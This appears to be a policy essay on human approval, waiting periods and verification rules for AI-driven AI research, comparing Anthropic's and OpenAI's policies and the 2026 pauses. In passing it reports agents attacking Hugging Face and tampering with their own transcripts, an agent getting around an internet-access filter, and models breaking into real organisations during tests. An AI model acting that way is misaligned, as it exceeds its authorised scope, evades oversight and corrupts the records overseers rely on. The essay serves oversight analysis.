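The policy counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The company said on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded, from her own reading of the policy and METR's findings, that Anthropic had crossed it.

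Under the February text, meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically and seek outside review of its reports. It would have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, but with leads of a few months it will rarely have such evidence.

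People do approve some decisions under the policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must also approve the report.

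Unlike an approval requirement, the policy lets the company put a new model to work on large-scale autonomous research between reports, then publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of determining that the policy covers that model. If software were doubling every month, the model could help produce about one doubling before the discussion appeared. The policy also doesn't require anyone to approve each AI-made change to a training method or tool.

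The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level.

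As written, this is a stronger commitment to slow down than Anthropic's, because it calls for a halt whether or not OpenAI is ahead. But it requires the halt only at or near full automation, when the feedback loop may already be fast. The framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

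### What the companies did in 2026

The companies were more cautious than their policies required, at least in the second half of 2026. Most of the pauses came after something went wrong.

On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which prepares a model for release, on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

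A second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter restricting its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI made the restart depend on its own confidence in additional safeguards, not on a date or an outside decision.

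While it lasted, this pause interrupted the feedback loop more than any of the others. Without tools, the most capable models couldn't run experiments, so they could no longer do much of the work of improving their successors, though less capable models could continue.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. A company that cancels a release loses sales and makes users wait, but the cancellation doesn't by itself stop the company from using the model in its own research.

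Anthropic's first pause affected reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error. In late July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

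When Anthropic later postponed its next main training run from November to January, the case was different because no incident prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the company acted in advance to hold itself to a higher standard, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general release of new ones. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports.

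One part of that programme resembles an approval requirement. Before Anthropic uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses how the advance would affect safety and how easily people could monitor the resulting models. The delay this adds depends on what counts as significant, who decides and whether the assessment can happen while other training is under way.

The delays probably set back dangerous capabilities by much less time than they lasted. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where leading companies are often only a few months apart. But research continued during the postponement. Lifland estimates from his model that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect. In his model, the 14-day waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept it in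 place throughout the acceleration.

Critics also find that rule's 14-day wait too short. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after full recursive self-improvement begins. Waiting 14 days for each would cause a total delay of 84 days, or less if older models could do useful work in the meantime.

Anthropic also gave up a larger part of its lead when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is some evidence that a company will accept a real competitive loss when it considers a particular model dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept one every month for changes that look harmless.

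The pauses may also be easier to justify politically than a standing rule. After an attack on another company, executives can easily explain to staff and investors why they have stopped. They have to keep justifying an approval requirement through long periods when reviewers find nothing wrong and everyone can see how much time it takes.

### Whether outsiders could tell

A company that wants credit for slowing down, or wants its competitors to slow down too, has to convince outsiders that it has done so. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, argues that Anthropic's postponement is unconvincing because outsiders never saw the original November date, won't see training start, and have no say in when Anthropic's safety work is good enough.

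The blog gives one reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned delaying a training run by more than a month, and a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

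The 14-day rule covers research meant to improve the capabilities of future models but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic decides which category a project falls into. A better method for training models to follow instructions, for example, could serve both purposes. If the company called it safety work, the new model could start on it immediately.

Embedded evaluators might settle such questions. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. An evaluator with access like an employee's could compare the date training ended with records of the model's later work, and question researchers about projects in the grey area. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea of giving independent evaluators such access.

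METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how secrecy could still make compliance hard to check. Anthropic said it made redactions because the details might help other developers go faster, but competitors would need the same details to check how fast Anthropic is going. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. For a rule that binds competitors, an evaluator could publish only whether each company had complied and keep the evidence confidential, but this would work only if all the companies trusted the evaluator.

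McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, where it stood against its policy and what new safety steps it was taking. Five days later, the company announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, and Amodei described new steps on 30 November. Neither document contains the records outsiders would need to measure the pace themselves.

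Any inspection also depends on accurate records. In the Hugging Face attack, agents acted outside their intended scope and tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which shows that a rule depends on the AI systems complying with it.

### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require a person to approve AI-made changes to AI systems. The closest rules concern transparency. Chan and colleagues cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027), and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They conclude that existing reporting frameworks don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

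Because the feedback loop runs on internal use, regulators who learned about a model only at release would be too late to slow it.

California's act, as passed in 2025, could give a voluntary approval rule some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A company that wrote an approval requirement into its framework would have to comply with it, but the company chooses what the framework contains and can revise it. Anthropic handles its obligations under such laws in separate compliance documents, so these laws don't automatically make its Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable.

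The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That duty covers supervising a system in use and doesn't give anyone a veto over how an AI company builds its next model.

Besides auditors inside companies, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allow development to continue only if companies take adequate safety measures, such as monitoring automated research, or consult a wider range of people. Governments could also require independent evaluators to examine AI systems before a company uses them internally. This would provide an outside check when an approval requirement needs one, before the new system starts helping with research. The evaluations would still apply to whole systems, so companies would need another rule for smaller changes.

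### Rules that would bind rivals

If every competitor has to wait equally long, no company falls behind by waiting. Companies could arrange this with a conditional promise, in which each slows down if the others do. Anthropic made such a pledge in June. Tech Trenches dismissed it, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse. That objection is strong when the promise requires every company to agree, but it would be weaker if a law could compel the companies that refused.

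The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Even if AI companies agree to slow down, they still need government, because rivals that jointly limit what they produce may break competition law, and a voluntary agreement can collapse as soon as one company thinks another is cheating.

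The Associated Press reported that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Those steps could help people find out whether a company follows its own rules. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and none of these measures sets a minimum wait or requires approval of individual changes.

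A law could set the same wait for every American developer. That would considerably change how much delay is tolerable, because the lead that mattered would be the country's lead over China. If Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is right, the United States could stay ahead despite the roughly two months that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would add. It might also stay ahead despite the ten months in the approval example, but only if its lead is near the top of his range.

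Epoch's figures suggest a smaller American lead. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so the four-month gap between open and closed models may be a better guide than the estimate of six to twelve months. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but an approval rule that seems workable with a lead of six to twelve months could be too slow with a lead of four.

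China would also have to accept similar limits for the delay to outlast the American lead. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Amodei welcomed the agreement. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, and the dialogue could lead to limits later, but neither slows development now.

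The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) goes much further, proposing a plan built around an international agreement to slow AI down. Lifland would like the United States to first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that both countries could accept.

Such an agreement needs verification, because each side would gain by secretly continuing. Chan and colleagues list Plan A among the works on how to check compliance, and they want governments to prepare the tools in advance. What inspectors would need depends on the rule:

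| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | Which changes AI made, which took effect, and whether an authorised person approved each one first |
| Waiting period | When training ended, and what the model worked on during the wait |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | How much computing power each developer has, and how much of it goes to research |

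An approval requirement is probably harder for a foreign inspector to check than a waiting period or a cap on computing power. A developer can make an important change with a few lines of code, and a signature doesn't show that anyone read the proposal. With a waiting period, the inspector has fewer events to check but still has to follow what a model does inside the company. Checking a cap on computing power starts with large data centres, which are hard to hide, but the inspector also needs access to what the machines are running to tell research apart from other uses.

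This may be one reason to combine the rules. An international agreement could limit computing power or set waiting periods, and each government or company could require human approval of changes within those limits. The shared limit would provide most of the delay. Companies could then give reviewers time without losing ground to competitors, as long as the reviews took no longer than the wait everyone already faced.

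Lifland's fallback, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, is for the United States to resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down. The American lead would then limit how long the United States could delay, and any time taken by human approval would count against that limit.
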